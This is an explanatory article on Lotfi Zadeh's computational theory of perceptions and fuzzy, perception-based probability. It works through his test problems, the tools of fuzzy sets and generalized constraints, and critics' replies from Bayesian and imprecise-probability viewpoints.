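# Zadeh's computational theory of perceptions and perception-based probability

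## Vague statements about chance and the tools for describing them

The computational theory of perceptions is a proposal for making machines reason from statements in ordinary words, such as "it is likely to rain tomorrow", as well as from measurements. Lotfi Zadeh (1921–2017), an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, and the founder of fuzzy set theory, put it forward in the late 1990s. By "perception" he meant a judgement of size, time, distance, likelihood and so on, expressed in ordinary language. He paired the proposal with a generalized probability theory, which he called perception-based, where events, chances and the relations between quantities may all be vague. Some critics replied that ordinary probability already handles such statements. Others thought that probability needed loosening, but only enough to allow upper and lower bounds in place of single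 numbers.

### Three test problems

Zadeh argued largely by example. In *A Challenge to Bayesians (augmented version)*, a message to his Berkeley research group's mailing list, he described looking at a box of balls of various sizes and forming the impressions that there are about twenty balls, most are large, and a few are small. He then asked how likely a ball drawn at random is to be neither large nor small. He was challenging Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in. In his view, they believed without question that probability theory can handle any kind of information.

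The same message contains the Robert problem. Usually Robert returns from work at about 6 pm. What is the probability that he is home at 6:30? In *The Robert Example (corrected)*, Zadeh added a decision that depends on the answer. A caller who wants to reach Robert at 6:30 must choose between a person-to-person call at price *a* and a station-to-station call at price *b*. (Under the old operator service, a person-to-person call cost more, but the caller paid only if the named person came to the phone.) Suppose that somebody in the house always answers. If P is the probability that Robert is home, the person-to-person call costs *aP* on average and the station-to-station call costs *b*, so the person-to-person call is the better buy whenever P is below *b/a*. At prices of $5 and $4 the break-even point is 0.8, so the caller needs to judge from "usually" whether P is above or below 0.8.

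Zadeh also gave harder versions. In one, Robert usually leaves the office at about 5:30 and usually takes about 30 minutes to get home. In another, his travel time depends on when he leaves: usually about 25 minutes if he leaves at about 5:15, and about 35 if he leaves at about 5:45. Zadeh also asked how early in the evening the probability of finding Robert at home becomes *high*, which is itself a vague word.

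The Swedes problem is the shortest. In *From Computing with Numbers to Computing with Words* (2002, a reprint of a January 1999 article), Zadeh asked for the average height of Swedes given only that most Swedes are tall.

With exact counts and measurements, each of these problems would be easy. If the box held exactly twenty balls, fourteen of them large and three small, three would be neither and the answer would be 0.15. The verbal description doesn't give these counts. It also doesn't specify where medium ends and large begins, so even measuring every ball would not settle the answer.

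A second difficulty is that the premises would not determine a single answer even if the words were precise. If "most" means twelve to seventeen of the twenty balls and "a few" means two to four, then anywhere from none to six balls are neither large nor small, and the probability of drawing one is between 0 and 0.3. The same happens with the Swedes, even if "most" means exactly 80 per cent and "tall" means 180 cm or more. Their average height could be 176 cm, if the tall Swedes are all 180 cm and the rest 160 cm, or 187 cm, if the tall ones are 190 cm and the rest 175 cm. Zadeh, however, attributed the difficulty to the words, writing that probability theory has no mechanism for representing the meaning of a perception in a form that lends itself to computation.

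### Rough chances and vague events

*Definition of a Bayesian Network* (Weiss, 2001) uses the example of a commuter called Jane to distinguish two kinds of vagueness that are easily confused. Weiss wrote it as part of an exchange that included Zadeh, on a mailing list about uncertainty in artificial intelligence.

In one case the event is precisely defined but its probability is only approximate. Whether Jane arrives home before 6:30 can be checked with a clock, but the speaker can only put the probability at "about 75%". Weiss saw nothing mysterious in this. Jane's train may be late for any number of reasons that nobody has listed, and a rough figure may be enough for somebody deciding when to start cooking dinner.

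In the other case the chances are exact and the event is vague. Someone might know the probability of Jane arriving home at each minute and want to know the probability that she comes home *early*. More data about trains would not help, because "early" has no defined boundary.

The Robert problem in its basic form belongs with the rough chances, because being home at 6:30 is a sharp event and only the caller's knowledge of it is vague. The balls problem has both kinds of vagueness, because "neither large nor small" has no sharp boundary and the make-up of the box is known only roughly. Weiss would have preferred to begin with the pure cases, where people agree more, and add complexity afterwards. He also regarded ordinary language as a separate issue from fuzziness, because one can write down an explicit rule for "early" and compute with it without asking what English speakers mean by the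 word.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) draws a related distinction between vague and unspecific evidence. Evidence that a coin's bias towards heads is about 2/3 is vague but specific, and evidence that the bias is definitely between 2/3 and 1 is unspecific but not vague. Zadeh built his tools chiefly for vague evidence, while theorists of upper and lower probability built theirs chiefly for unspecific evidence, which explains some of the misunderstanding between them.

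### The tools

A fuzzy set is a set to which things belong to a degree between 0 and 1, and its membership function gives each thing its degree. An ordinary set is the special case in which the only degrees are 0 and 1. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) used the example of the real numbers "much greater than 1", with sample degrees of 0 for the number 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a description precise, albeit subjective. Another person might give 10 a degree of 0.3, but either function would assign every number an exact degree.

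Zadeh extended "not", "or" and "and" to fuzzy sets with three rules. A ball might, for example, be large to degree 0.6 and small to degree 0.1.

- The complement ("not") subtracts from 1. The ball is not large to degree 0.4 and not small to degree 0.9.
- The union ("or") takes the larger degree, or max. The ball is large or small to degree 0.6.
- The intersection ("and") takes the smaller degree, or min. The ball is neither large nor small, that is, not large and not small, to degree 0.4.

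The rules fit together as they do for ordinary sets, so subtracting the 0.6 for "large or small" from 1 gives the same 0.4. Max is justified because it gives the smallest fuzzy set that contains both originals, just as min gives the largest one contained in both. Zadeh compared the two operations to sieves. Two sieves in series pass only what the finer mesh lets through, which corresponds to min, and two side by side pass whatever gets through the coarser one, which corresponds to max. One law of ordinary sets fails, because the ball is both large and not large to degree 0.4, where an ordinary set would give 0.

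An alpha-cut of a fuzzy set is the ordinary set of all things whose degree of membership is at least some chosen level, alpha. Among Zadeh's sample numbers, the cut of "much greater than 1" at level 0.2 contains 10, 100 and 500, and the cut at 0.95 contains only 100 and 500. Raising the level shrinks the set, so each cut contains the cuts at higher levels, and all the cuts together give the same information as the membership function.

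Weiss used this stack to find the probability that Jane gets home early. Suppose that she arrives at 5:30 with probability 0.1, at 5:45 with 0.2, at 6:00 with 0.4, and later with 0.3. Suppose also that 5:30 counts as early to degree 1, 5:45 to degree 0.6, 6:00 to degree 0.2, and anything later to degree 0. "Early" is then read as "by a cut-off time", where the cut-off can be any time in the alpha-cut. At level 1 the only cut-off is 5:30, so the probability of an early arrival is 0.1. At level 0.6 the cut-off can be 5:30 or 5:45, so the probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. At level 0.2 it ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. Together, these ranges form a fuzzy set of probabilities. According to Weiss, this gives a decision-maker an answer with a measure of confidence attached, which can be translated back into words if the user wants them.

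A possibility distribution is a membership function used to describe an unknown value. If Mary is known to be 25, the membership function for "young" describes how well the word fits her, say to degree 0.8. If all that is known is that Mary is young, the same function describes how possible each age is, so 25 is possible to degree 0.8. Zadeh wrote this as Poss{X = u} = μ(u), where X is the unknown quantity, u is a value it might take and μ is the membership function. Possibilities need not add up to 1. For example, "Robert returned at about 6" might make 6:00 fully possible and both 5:45 and 6:15 possible to degree 0.5, for a total of 2.

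Ordinary probability gives every event a number from 0 to 1, gives the certain event 1, and gives "A or B" the sum of the two numbers whenever A and B cannot both happen. If an urn holds ninety marbles and thirty are red, the probability of drawing a red one at random is 1/3 and that of drawing another colour is 2/3, which add up to 1.

If the other sixty marbles are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, the urn is the one the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how an imprecise account can model it with a credal set, the set of all probability distributions compatible with what is known. These distributions range from one for an urn with no blue marbles to one for an urn with sixty. An event's lower probability is the lowest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. Blue and yellow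 each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. For red, both are 1/3.

The credal set contains more information than the separate bounds. The bounds for blue and yellow imply only that "blue or yellow" has a probability between 0 and 1, but every distribution in the set gives it exactly 2/3, because each marble that one colour gains the other loses. The general name for this approach, which the statistician Peter Walley worked out at length in 1991, is imprecise probability. A distribution is either compatible with the evidence, and so in the credal set, or it is not. Zadeh's fuzzy probabilities allow degrees of membership. He treats "likely" as a fuzzy set of numbers, to which 0.9 might belong fully and 0.7 only to degree 0.5.

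### From fuzzy sets to Z-numbers

Zadeh did not initially oppose exact probabilities. Seising (2011), in *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages*, describes a 1950 article in which Zadeh imagined a machine deciding admissions at Columbia University. It would accept applicants whose probability of earning a degree was above 60 per cent and reject those whose probability of failing the first year was above 20 per cent. Some ten years later, in an article that he dated to 1961 and Seising to May 1962, Zadeh called for a mathematics of "fuzzy or cloudy quantities" that probability distributions could not describe. The idea of graded membership came to him in July 1964. In *Fuzzy Sets*, published the next year, he insisted that the notion was "completely nonstatistical in nature", although a membership function can look much like a probability function.

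Zadeh hoped that economists, psychologists, linguists and others who study human affairs would use fuzzy set theory. In 1973 he offered them the linguistic variable, whose values are words. Age, for instance, can take the values "young", "middle-aged" and "old". He argued in the same paper that as a system grows more complex, it becomes almost impossible to make statements about it that are both precise and significant. The people who responded were mostly engineers. Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian used fuzzy rules to control a small steam engine, and by Seising's account this set off the fuzzy boom in Japan, while Zadeh's original purpose received little attention for decades.

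Some of Zadeh's most eminent colleagues were openly hostile to his ideas, and he reprinted their remarks in his own article. Rudolf Kalman, the control theorist after whom the Kalman filter is named, heard him present the linguistic variable in 1972 and said the proposals could be criticized ferociously, even brutally, on technical grounds. He attributed their appeal to the climate of the times and called fuzzification "a kind of scientific permissiveness". In 1975 William Kahan, a mathematician and computer scientist who worked a few doors from Zadeh at Berkeley, called fuzzy theory "wrong, wrong, and pernicious". He said that ordinary logic would better solve any problem he could think of, and he feared that the theory would encourage the kind of imprecise thinking that had already caused so much trouble.

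Kahan was still criticizing Zadeh's work in March 1994, when the journalist Jack Woehr watched him stand up at a conference in Phoenix and attack it for three minutes. According to Woehr's *Lotfi Visions Part 1*, Kahan argued this time that fuzzy logic has no scientific content because it makes no claims that a test could refute. Zadeh told Woehr that he and Kahan were very good friends, and showed him a note in which Kahan hoped Zadeh would live long enough to receive a medal from the President for so successfully distracting the Japanese.

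The theory of perceptions grew out of this work in stages. In 1978 Zadeh proposed fuzzy sets as the basis for a theory of possibility. In the title of a 1996 paper, he equated fuzzy logic with computing with words, meaning computation whose inputs and outputs are sentences. The January 1999 article made computing with words the foundation for a computational theory of perceptions, which Zadeh described as still in its initial stages. In *A New Direction in AI* (2001), he argued for the theory to artificial intelligence researchers.

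In 2002, Zadeh published a long paper in a statistics journal that rebuilt probability theory to handle sentences like the one about Robert. He widened the scheme again in *Toward a generalized theory of uncertainty (GTU)* (2005). His last major addition came at ninety, in *A Note on Z-numbers* (2011), which paired a vague value with a vague statement of how reliable it is, as in "about 45 min, very sure". A later review, *A Decade of the Z-Numbers*, counted at least four extensions of the definition.

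## Zadeh's argument that machines need to reason from perceptions

Zadeh began with tasks that people do well without measuring or calculating, such as parking a car or summarizing a long story. He thought that the brain manages them by working with perceptions of distance, speed, likelihood, intent and other attributes. He contrasted this ability with a scientific tradition of respect for numbers, which he illustrated with Lord Kelvin's 1883 remark that knowledge one cannot express in numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". He credited the tradition with the moon landings and the dating of ancient rocks, but thought that it had left scientists with no method for computing with perceptions. He thought that machines would need such a method to do these tasks, and he took the human mind as his model.

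### Perceptions and measurements

In Zadeh's usage, a measurement is a sharp value, such as 52 years or 4.37 metres, and a perception is a description such as "about 50" or "quite near". He argued that perceptions are imprecise because the senses and the brain can resolve only so much detail and store only so much information.

Zadeh called perceptions f-granular. The *f* stands for fuzzy, because the classes that people perceive have no sharp edges. For example, there is no birthday on which a person stops being young. "Granular" means that people group values that are similar, close to one another, hard to tell apart or useful for the same purpose. Someone guessing a stranger's age chooses from something like very young, young, middle-aged, old and very old, rather than from a hundred whole numbers.

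Clumps can also have sharp edges, as do whole years of age and the steps into which a digital recorder divides a sound. Zadeh knew that scientists and engineers routinely use sharp clumps, but he objected that these miss the blur in most human perceptions. Everyone divides the body into head, neck, chest and so on, for example, but nobody can say to the millimetre where the neck stops. He regarded blurred clumps as a kind of data compression that discards most of the detail but keeps enough for a sensible decision.

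Zadeh (2002), in *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic*, described a natural language as basically a system for describing perceptions, and he argued that the descriptions have the same blurred boundaries and clumped values as the perceptions. When a hotel guest asks how long the drive to the airport takes and the concierge answers "about 20–25 minutes", the answer expresses the concierge's perception in a form that a machine could also store and process. A theory of computing with perceptions can therefore take sentences as its inputs and outputs.

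Limited resolution does not by itself justify using fuzzy sets, however. A bathroom scale also has limited resolution, and an engineer would describe its readings with a margin of error or a probability distribution. Zadeh addressed this choice in 2003, when correspondents asked him what "approximately *a*" means for a number *a*. An interval around *a* is the simplest reading, but it has sharp edges and perceptions generally don't. A probability distribution has soft edges, but he objected that one cannot form "not", "and" and "or" with distributions. Fuzzy sets have rules for all three. He preferred to ask how well a given number fits one's perception of "approximately *a*", on a scale from 0 to 1, and to treat the answers as a fuzzy set.

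Zadeh mentioned that one could instead ask how probable the phrase "approximately 50" is, given that the number is 47. He found this question less natural and harder to answer. He may be right, but the answers would form much the same curve, high near 50 and falling away on both sides. His preference rests on convenience and on how people find it easiest to report their judgements, so it doesn't show that perceptions must be fuzzy sets.

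### Four reasons for using words

In his 1999 article Zadeh listed four rationales for computing with words, and gave each a blunt name.

The *don't know* rationale applies when nobody has figures good enough to compute with. Zadeh's example was a decision whose probabilities and utilities (how much the person choosing values each outcome) are poorly defined. Someone wondering whether to change careers could write down a 0.37 chance of success, but they would be making up the second decimal place, and "not very likely" would more honestly describe what they know.

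The *don't need* rationale applies when a task tolerates imprecision, whether or not figures are available. Parking is the standard example. A 4.5-metre car in a six-metre space can stop anywhere within a range of 1.5 metres, so the driver needs only a few glances. If the car had to stop within a millimetre of a mark, the driver would need instruments and perhaps most of an afternoon. Zadeh thought designers should exploit this tolerance because doing so makes solutions cheaper and more robust.

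Zadeh's *can't solve* category covered problems that numerical computing could not solve. His example was automated driving in city traffic, a judgement based on what engineers had managed by 1999. His *can't define* category covered concepts too complex to define with numerical criteria, such as causality. People understand each other when they say that overeating causes obesity, although some people overeat and stay thin.

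These reasons do not all lead to Zadeh's own method. Someone who accepts *don't know* and *don't need* could use round numbers or ranges instead. *Can't define* is awkward for Zadeh because his method needs a membership function for each vague word before it can compute anything. Someone who cannot define causality will have trouble supplying a membership function for "causes".

### Independence and other all-or-nothing concepts

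For years Zadeh had answered questions about fuzzy logic and probability by saying that the two complement each other. In the 2002 paper he went further and argued that probability theory should be based on fuzzy logic instead of two-valued logic, in which every statement is either true or false. He admitted that this might sound like "a voice in the wilderness", but had no doubt that the idea would eventually win wide acceptance. He supported his argument with three criticisms of the existing theory.

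His first complaint was that the theory's basic concepts are all-or-nothing, although reality is a matter of degree. Two events A and B are independent if the probability that both happen, P(A, B), equals P(A) × P(B). Zadeh asked at what point A and B stop being independent if the two sides differ by a small amount, epsilon, and epsilon grows. He compared this to the ancient sorites paradox, in which grains are removed from a heap one at a time and nobody can say when it stops being a heap. He said the same of normality (whether a quantity follows the bell curve) and of almost all the theory's other concepts.

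The textbook definition answers the question, since independence ends as soon as epsilon is anything other than zero. A heap has no such definition, so independence is more like being a circle. A slightly squashed circle is not a circle, and geometers use a separate number, the eccentricity, to measure how squashed it is.

Statisticians can measure degrees of dependence. If A and B each have a probability of 0.5, independence requires P(A, B) to be 0.25. If it is 0.26, the correlation between the two events is 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always occur together. If it is 0.35, the correlation is 0.4, and if it is 0.5, the correlation is 1. Mutual information, which measures how much learning about one event reduces uncertainty about the other, rises over the same three cases from about 0.001 bits to 0.12 bits to 1 bit. Statisticians also measure departures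 from the bell curve by a distribution's lopsidedness and the weight of its tails. These measures express matters of degree without a change of logic.

Zadeh's worry is more justified when people assume independence to simplify a long calculation. In a message of August 2001, Zadeh asked whether imprecision builds up as it passes through a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which missing links stand for assumptions of independence. It can build up, as a simple example shows. Ten independent events with a probability of 0.5 each will all occur with a probability of about 0.00098. If each event after the first has a probability of 0.52 when the earlier ones have occurred, the figure is about 0.00139, which is 42 per cent higher. Small departures from independence can therefore matter a good deal, though their effect can be calculated with ordinary probability.

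In the same message, Zadeh pointed out a more surprising kind of brittleness. If every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. If "every" is weakened to "nearly every", the conclusion no longer follows, and the probability of C given A can be anything from 0 to 1. Zadeh found this counterintuitive, but a simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose that an island has 10,000 birds, of which 50 are penguins, and that all the others fly. Every penguin is a bird and 99.5 per cent of the birds fly, yet no penguin does. A theory that concluded from these premises that penguins probably fly would be worse than one that drew no conclusion.

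Probability theory also allows one to work out when the chain is safe:

P(not C | A) ≤ P(not B | A) + P(not C | B) × P(B) / P(A)

The vertical bar means "given", and the last factor is how many times more common B is than A. For penguins the factor is 200. Since 0.005 × 200 is 1, the formula puts no limit on the share of penguins that cannot fly. For a group making up half the island's birds, the factor is 2, so at most 1 per cent of that group can be flightless.

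### From 99 per cent of professors to one professor

Zadeh's second complaint also uses the example of Robert, who is now a professor. If 99 per cent of professors have a PhD, what is the probability that Robert has one? According to Zadeh, probability theory gives only the answer "between 0 and 1", which is no help. He called this the dilemma of "it is possible but not probable".

Zadeh was right that the axioms alone do not yield 0.99, because the percentage describes a group and Robert might be the exception. But the axioms do limit which probabilities someone can assign. If there are exactly 100 professors and 99 have PhDs, anyone who knows this must give them probabilities of having a PhD that add up to 99, the expected number of PhDs. At most one professor can therefore have a probability of 0, and at most two can have a probability of 0.5 or less. If nothing known sets any professor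 apart from the others, it is reasonable to give them all the same probability, which must be 0.99.

Philosophers call this last step direct inference. It goes from the proportion of a class that has some feature to the probability that a particular member has it, assuming one knows nothing else relevant about that member. Zadeh had found a real gap between proportions and single cases, because this assumption can fail. If Robert teaches painting at an art college where only 30 per cent of the professors have PhDs, 0.99 is a bad estimate. He belongs to both classes and to many others, and there is no generally accepted rule for choosing among them, although a common piece of advice is to use the narrowest class for which there are decent figures.

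Fuzzy logic does not remove the doubt about direct inference, the step from a proportion in a group to a probability for one of its members. Suppose somebody argues from "most young men are healthy" and "Robert is young" to "it is likely that Robert is healthy". This is still direct inference, with "most" in place of 99 per cent and "likely" in place of 0.99, and Robert might be in a hospital bed. If the step is illegitimate for professors, it is also illegitimate for young men, because making the proportion vaguer does not justify it.

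In 2003 Zadeh wrote that a probability of 0.99 or more would be correct for a professor drawn at random, with each professor equally likely to be drawn. He attached the same condition to the fuzzy version of the inference. Under that condition, ordinary probability gives the answer too. He also warned that lawyers who argue from a proportion to a particular person often assume random selection without justifying it. The warning is a good one, but it does not depend on whether truth comes in degrees.

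The general version of the complaint in Zadeh's 2002 paper also contains a slip. He wrote that if nearly all of B lies inside A, the probability of B given A can still be anything between 0 and 1. This is true, but if B is the professors and A is the people with PhDs, it is the probability that someone with a PhD is a professor. If 99 of 100 professors have PhDs and nobody else does, that probability is 100 per cent. If 9,900 people have PhDs in all, it is 1 per cent. The question about Robert concerned the reverse, the probability that a professor has a PhD.

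### The meaning of sentences

Zadeh's last complaint, which he considered the most important, was that probability theory cannot represent what sentences in ordinary language mean. He made the same complaint about the box of balls, and he had long held a version of it. Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, was already asking how anyone could get from such a sentence to the likelihood that Mary is not very young.

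*A Challenge to Bayesians* gives the example of a woman called Michelle, whose age the speaker does not know. It is very unlikely that she is old, and likely that she is not young. The problem is to find the probability that she is neither. If "very unlikely" means 0.05, "likely" means 0.8, and nobody is both young and old, then she is old with probability 0.05 and young with probability 0.2, which leaves 0.75. If "very unlikely" can be anything from 0 to 0.1 and "likely" anything from 0.7 to 0.9, the answer ranges from 0.6 to 0.9. The only difficulty is in turning the words into numbers and deciding who counts as young or old.

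Probability theory has no rule for that step, just as arithmetic has no rule for turning "a dozen or so" into a number. A mathematician may think such a rule belongs outside the theory, but Zadeh wanted to include one because a machine that has to act on what people tell it will need it.

Zadeh debated this point in September 2001 with Kathryn Laskey of George Mason University, an advocate of Bayesian methods, on the mailing list that also carried Weiss's example of Jane. Zadeh had written that the standard axioms deal with neither imprecise probabilities nor imprecise events. An example is the probability of heart disease in somebody who is short of breath, when both conditions come in degrees. He concluded that probability theory had to be generalized.

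Laskey agreed that probability theory applies only to events that pass what she called the clarity test, meaning roughly that someone with all the facts could say whether the event had happened. But she did not understand why Zadeh called his examples perceptions. "Usually Robert returns from work at about 6 pm" is a statement in a language, and she placed it at the cognitive level, far above perception. To her, perception-based information would be the nerve impulses that follow when light reaches the retina or sound reaches the eardrum, or in a machine the intensities of a set of pixels. Turning such signals into a sentence takes a huge amount of processing.

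She wanted to understand that processing, by which a brain or a computer gets from pixels to a remark such as "that is a roughly circular shaped blob". She expected that once researchers understood it, the right way to reason with such remarks would become obvious. She suspected that reasoning directly from sentences, without that knowledge, was a dead end. The rules that fuzzy logicians use for "and" and "or", of which min and max are the best known, seemed to her like "epicycles", the extra circles astronomers once added to make an Earth-centred model match their observations. She added that she could be very wrong, and she urged people who disagreed to work on those rules.

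She also objected to the word "necessary". Zadeh could show necessity only by showing that ordinary probability and decision theory could not handle his problems, and she thought he had come "nowhere near" doing this.

Zadeh replied four days later that he started from natural-language descriptions of perceptions, such as "it is very unlikely that Jane is very rich", rather than from raw perceptions. He also repeated his complaint about meaning. He offered no proof of necessity, but he criticized the two alternatives that Laskey had named for imprecise probabilities, second-order probabilities and intervals.

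Zadeh's reply makes clear what he meant by "perception", but it weakens the examples he liked best. A driver who is parking steers by a constantly changing view and seldom puts any of it into words. "The kerb is close" conveys only a small part of what the driver sees. Parking therefore shows that people can act well without measuring anything, but not that they do so by reasoning from sentences. A theory that begins with sentences leaves out the stage Laskey was asking about. Zadeh's case is stronger for the caller who has heard when Robert usually gets home, or the guest who has only the concierge's estimate, because their information arrives in words.

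Laskey was also right about necessity. Even if probability theory needs a way to translate words into numbers, someone could add one without changing the rest of the theory.

Weiss, who joined the discussion the same day, argued that a word like "early" works because speakers and listeners share roughly the same reading of it, including its context. When people talk about coming home from work, for example, they might all ignore differences of about half an hour, and "early" makes sense only against that background. He thought that modelling how a community arrives at such a shared reading might require both fuzzy logic and probability. He was also wary of taking the human mind as a model. People handle chance well in familiar surroundings, but psychologists have recorded many inconsistent judgements about probability, so he would treat human performance as the minimum a machine should achieve.

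### Three dimensions of language

In the years after this exchange, Zadeh described the mismatch between probability theory and language in terms of separate dimensions. He held that a sentence can be partly certain, partly true or partly possible. "It is very likely that Robert is tall" combines partial certainty with partial possibility, because "tall" leaves a range of heights possible to different degrees. "It is quite true that Mary is rich" combines partial truth with partial possibility.

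Zadeh explained the difference between possibility and probability with the example of how many eggs a man called Hans eats for breakfast. If possibility measures how easily Hans could eat a given number of eggs, one egg has a possibility of 1, and five might have a possibility of 0.3. But the probability that he eats one egg tomorrow may be only 0.1, and the probability that he eats more than two may be zero.

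Zadeh considered ordinary probability one-dimensional because it has only degrees of certainty, whereas in his generalized theory everything "is, or is allowed to be, a matter of degree". He therefore thought that no amount of ingenuity within the existing theory would be enough. His argument depends on the three dimensions being separate. If a degree of truth were a kind of probability, such as the probability that a competent speaker would call Mary rich, one dimension would reduce to another.

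## How a sentence is turned into a constraint and computed with

Zadeh proposed a translation procedure to make up for probability theory's lack of a theory of meaning. It treats information as a limit on the value of something. "Mary is young" limits Mary's age, although the sentence contains neither the word "age" nor a number. In the three stages Zadeh set out in his 1999 article, a person or program rewrites each sentence as an explicit limit on a variable, works out what the limits imply for the quantity in question, and puts the result back into words. He called the limits generalized constraints and wrote them all in the form "X isr R", where X is the variable, R is whatever limits it, and r indicates the kind of limit. He pronounced "isr" as "ezar".

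### Finding the hidden variable

The translation depends on which question the sentence answers. If "Mary is young" answers "How old is Mary?", X is Age(Mary) and R is the fuzzy set "young", whose membership function serves as a possibility distribution for X. If it answers "Who is young?", X is the set of young people in some group, and the sentence requires that Mary belong to that set.

To make the translation precise, Zadeh used an explanatory database, the set of tables needed to check the sentence. The tables have column headings but no entries, because the aim at this stage is to fix what the sentence means, not to find out whether it is true. Each way of filling them in describes one way the world might be. The sentence about Mary needs two tables, POPULATION (with columns for name and age) and YOUNG (with columns for age and degree). Its meaning consists of two look-up procedures.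 One returns X, Mary's age in POPULATION, and the other returns R, the contents of YOUNG.

"Carol lives in a small city near San Francisco" needs three tables: POPULATION, now with a column for place of residence, SMALL, which gives each city's degree of smallness, and NEAR, which gives a degree for each pair of cities. X is Carol's city of residence. To get R, the procedure picks out the rows of NEAR in which one of the cities is San Francisco, and takes the intersection with SMALL. Suppose the tables contain these degrees:

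| City | Small | Near San Francisco | Possible home for Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausalito | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Berkeley | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Napa | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Oakland | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column takes the smaller of the other two degrees, by the min rule for "and".

A person who already understands the sentence has to choose the tables and fill in SMALL and NEAR by hand. Zadeh listed finding X, R and r as a basic problem of the method, and he called the effort this takes "depth". "Mary is young" is a shallow sentence. His example of a deep one was a forecast that a substantial rise in the price of oil is unlikely in the near future. The translator has to find a present price, a later price and the size of the rise between them, and then apply "substantial" to the rise, "near" to the future and "unlikely" to the whole.

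The modifier "very" squares the degree to which a word applies, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. If Mary is 25, she is young to degree μ = 0.8, very young to degree 0.64, and not very young to degree 0.36. (Zadeh printed the last example as "Mary is not young", but the formula he gave, 1 − μ², is the one for "not very young".) He called the squaring rule a convention that "should not be construed as a realistic approximation" to the way "very" works in a natural language.

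The warning matters because squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. If a man of 190 cm is tall to degree 1, he is also very tall to degree 1, and a man of 205 cm cannot be very tall to a higher degree. English speakers, however, would call the first man tall and keep "very tall" for the second. An answer that depends on "very" therefore needs a separately chosen membership function, which makes more work for the person doing the translation.

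### Kinds of limit

The letter r is there because sentences limit their variables in different ways. These are the main values that Zadeh gave it:

| r | Name | What R is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | equality | the value of X | Checkout time is 11 am |
| (blank) | possibilistic | the degree to which each value is possible | Mary is young |
| v | veristic | the degree to which each value truly applies | John is proficient in English (1), French (0.7) and German (0.6) |
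| p | probabilistic | a probability distribution | X is *a*, *b* or *c* with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 |
| u | usuality | a fuzzy set into which X usually falls | Usually Robert returns at about 6 pm |
| rs | random set | probabilities attached to sets of values | A marble is red with probability 1/3, and blue or yellow with probability 2/3 |
| fg | fuzzy graph | a function described by if-then rules | If X is small then Y is large |

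The usuality constraint "X isu R" is shorthand for saying that the probability of "X is R" is "usually", so it assigns a fuzzy probability to an event that may itself be fuzzy.

Possibilistic and veristic constraints are easy to confuse because R can be the same in both. "Robert moved to London some time between 1985 and 1990" is possibilistic, because the move happened in one year and the sentence leaves six candidates. "Robert lived in London from 1985 to 1990" is veristic, because he lived there in all six years. The two kinds also combine differently, so a program that confused them would give wrong dates from correct information. If someone else remembers that the move came between 1988 and 1993, the possible years are the intersection, 1988 to 1990. If Robert lived in London from 1985 to 1990 and also from 1988 to 1993, he lived there for the union of the two periods, 1985 to 1993.

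Zadeh also classed "John is half German, quarter French and quarter Italian" as veristic, with degrees of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. "Veristic" therefore covers two rather different kinds of degree, since these are shares of John's ancestry and have to add up to 1, while his degrees of proficiency in three languages don't have to.

Zadeh's generalized constraint language consists of the translated sentences and the ways of joining them with "and", "if … then", "is likely" and so on. He held that it can express far more than predicate logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". It is better at handling words such as "most", "usually" and "about", but only because someone supplies membership functions for them.

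Zadeh later called the part of ordinary language that can be translated in this way precisiated natural language. In *Granular Computing and Rough Set Theory*, slides for a lecture in Warsaw, Zadeh (2007) described it as a kind of dictionary with three columns and a set of rules for deduction. The first column holds a sentence, such as "Lily is young", the second its translation, "Age(Lily) is young", and the third its abstract pattern, "A(B) is C", which he called a protoform. "Most Swedes are tall" and "few professors are rich" have the same protoform, "Q A's are B's", so one rule of deduction can apply to both.

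The lecture also contains Zadeh's clearest reply to Kalman and Kahan's charge that he was encouraging loose thinking. He distinguished precision of value from precision of meaning. "X lies between 3 and 7" is imprecise about the value of X, but its meaning is exact. The same is true of "Lily is young" once "young" has a membership function. He recommended deliberately giving up precision of value where a task allows it, and then being exact about the meaning. He called this the fuzzy logic gambit, after the chess move in which a player gives up a pawn for a better position.

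### From one quantity to another

Once the sentences are in the form "X isr R", Zadeh needed rules for getting from the quantities they limit to the quantity that somebody wants to know. His main rule is the extension principle. Suppose that X is limited by the fuzzy set A and that another quantity is computed from X by a function f. A value v of this other quantity may come from several values u of X. The principle gives v the degree of the best-fitting one:

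μ_f(A)(v) = sup μ_A(u), over all u such that f(u) = v

Here "sup" means the largest value, or the level that the values approach if none of them is largest.

Zadeh gave an informal example. If Carol lives near Mary, and Mary lives near Pat, how far is Carol from Pat? Suppose "near" holds to degree 1 up to 1 km and falls steadily to 0 at 3 km. Carol and Pat can be furthest apart if Mary lives between them on a straight road, so that the two distances add up. If Carol lives 4 km from Pat, the best fit is two distances of 2 km, each of which is near to degree 0.5. Distances of 1 km and 3 km fit only to degree 0, because 3 km is not near at all. A separation of 4 km is therefore possible to degree 0.5. Anything up to 2 km is fully possible, and 6 km is impossible. Zadeh's verbal answer was that Carol lives "not far from" Pat.

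He also applied the principle to a bet. A box contains black and white balls in unknown numbers, but most are black. A player wins, say, $5 if a ball drawn at random is black and loses $10 if it is white. If the proportion of black balls is *p*, the average gain is 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 10. Suppose the degree to which a proportion counts as "most" rises linearly from 0 at 0.6 to 1 at 0.8 and stays at 1 above that. An average loss of $1 or more is then impossible, breaking even (at *p* = 2/3) is possible to degree 1/3, and average gains between $2 and $5 are fully possible. Zadeh admitted that when the average gain could be positive or negative, there is no uncontroversial rule for deciding whether to play.

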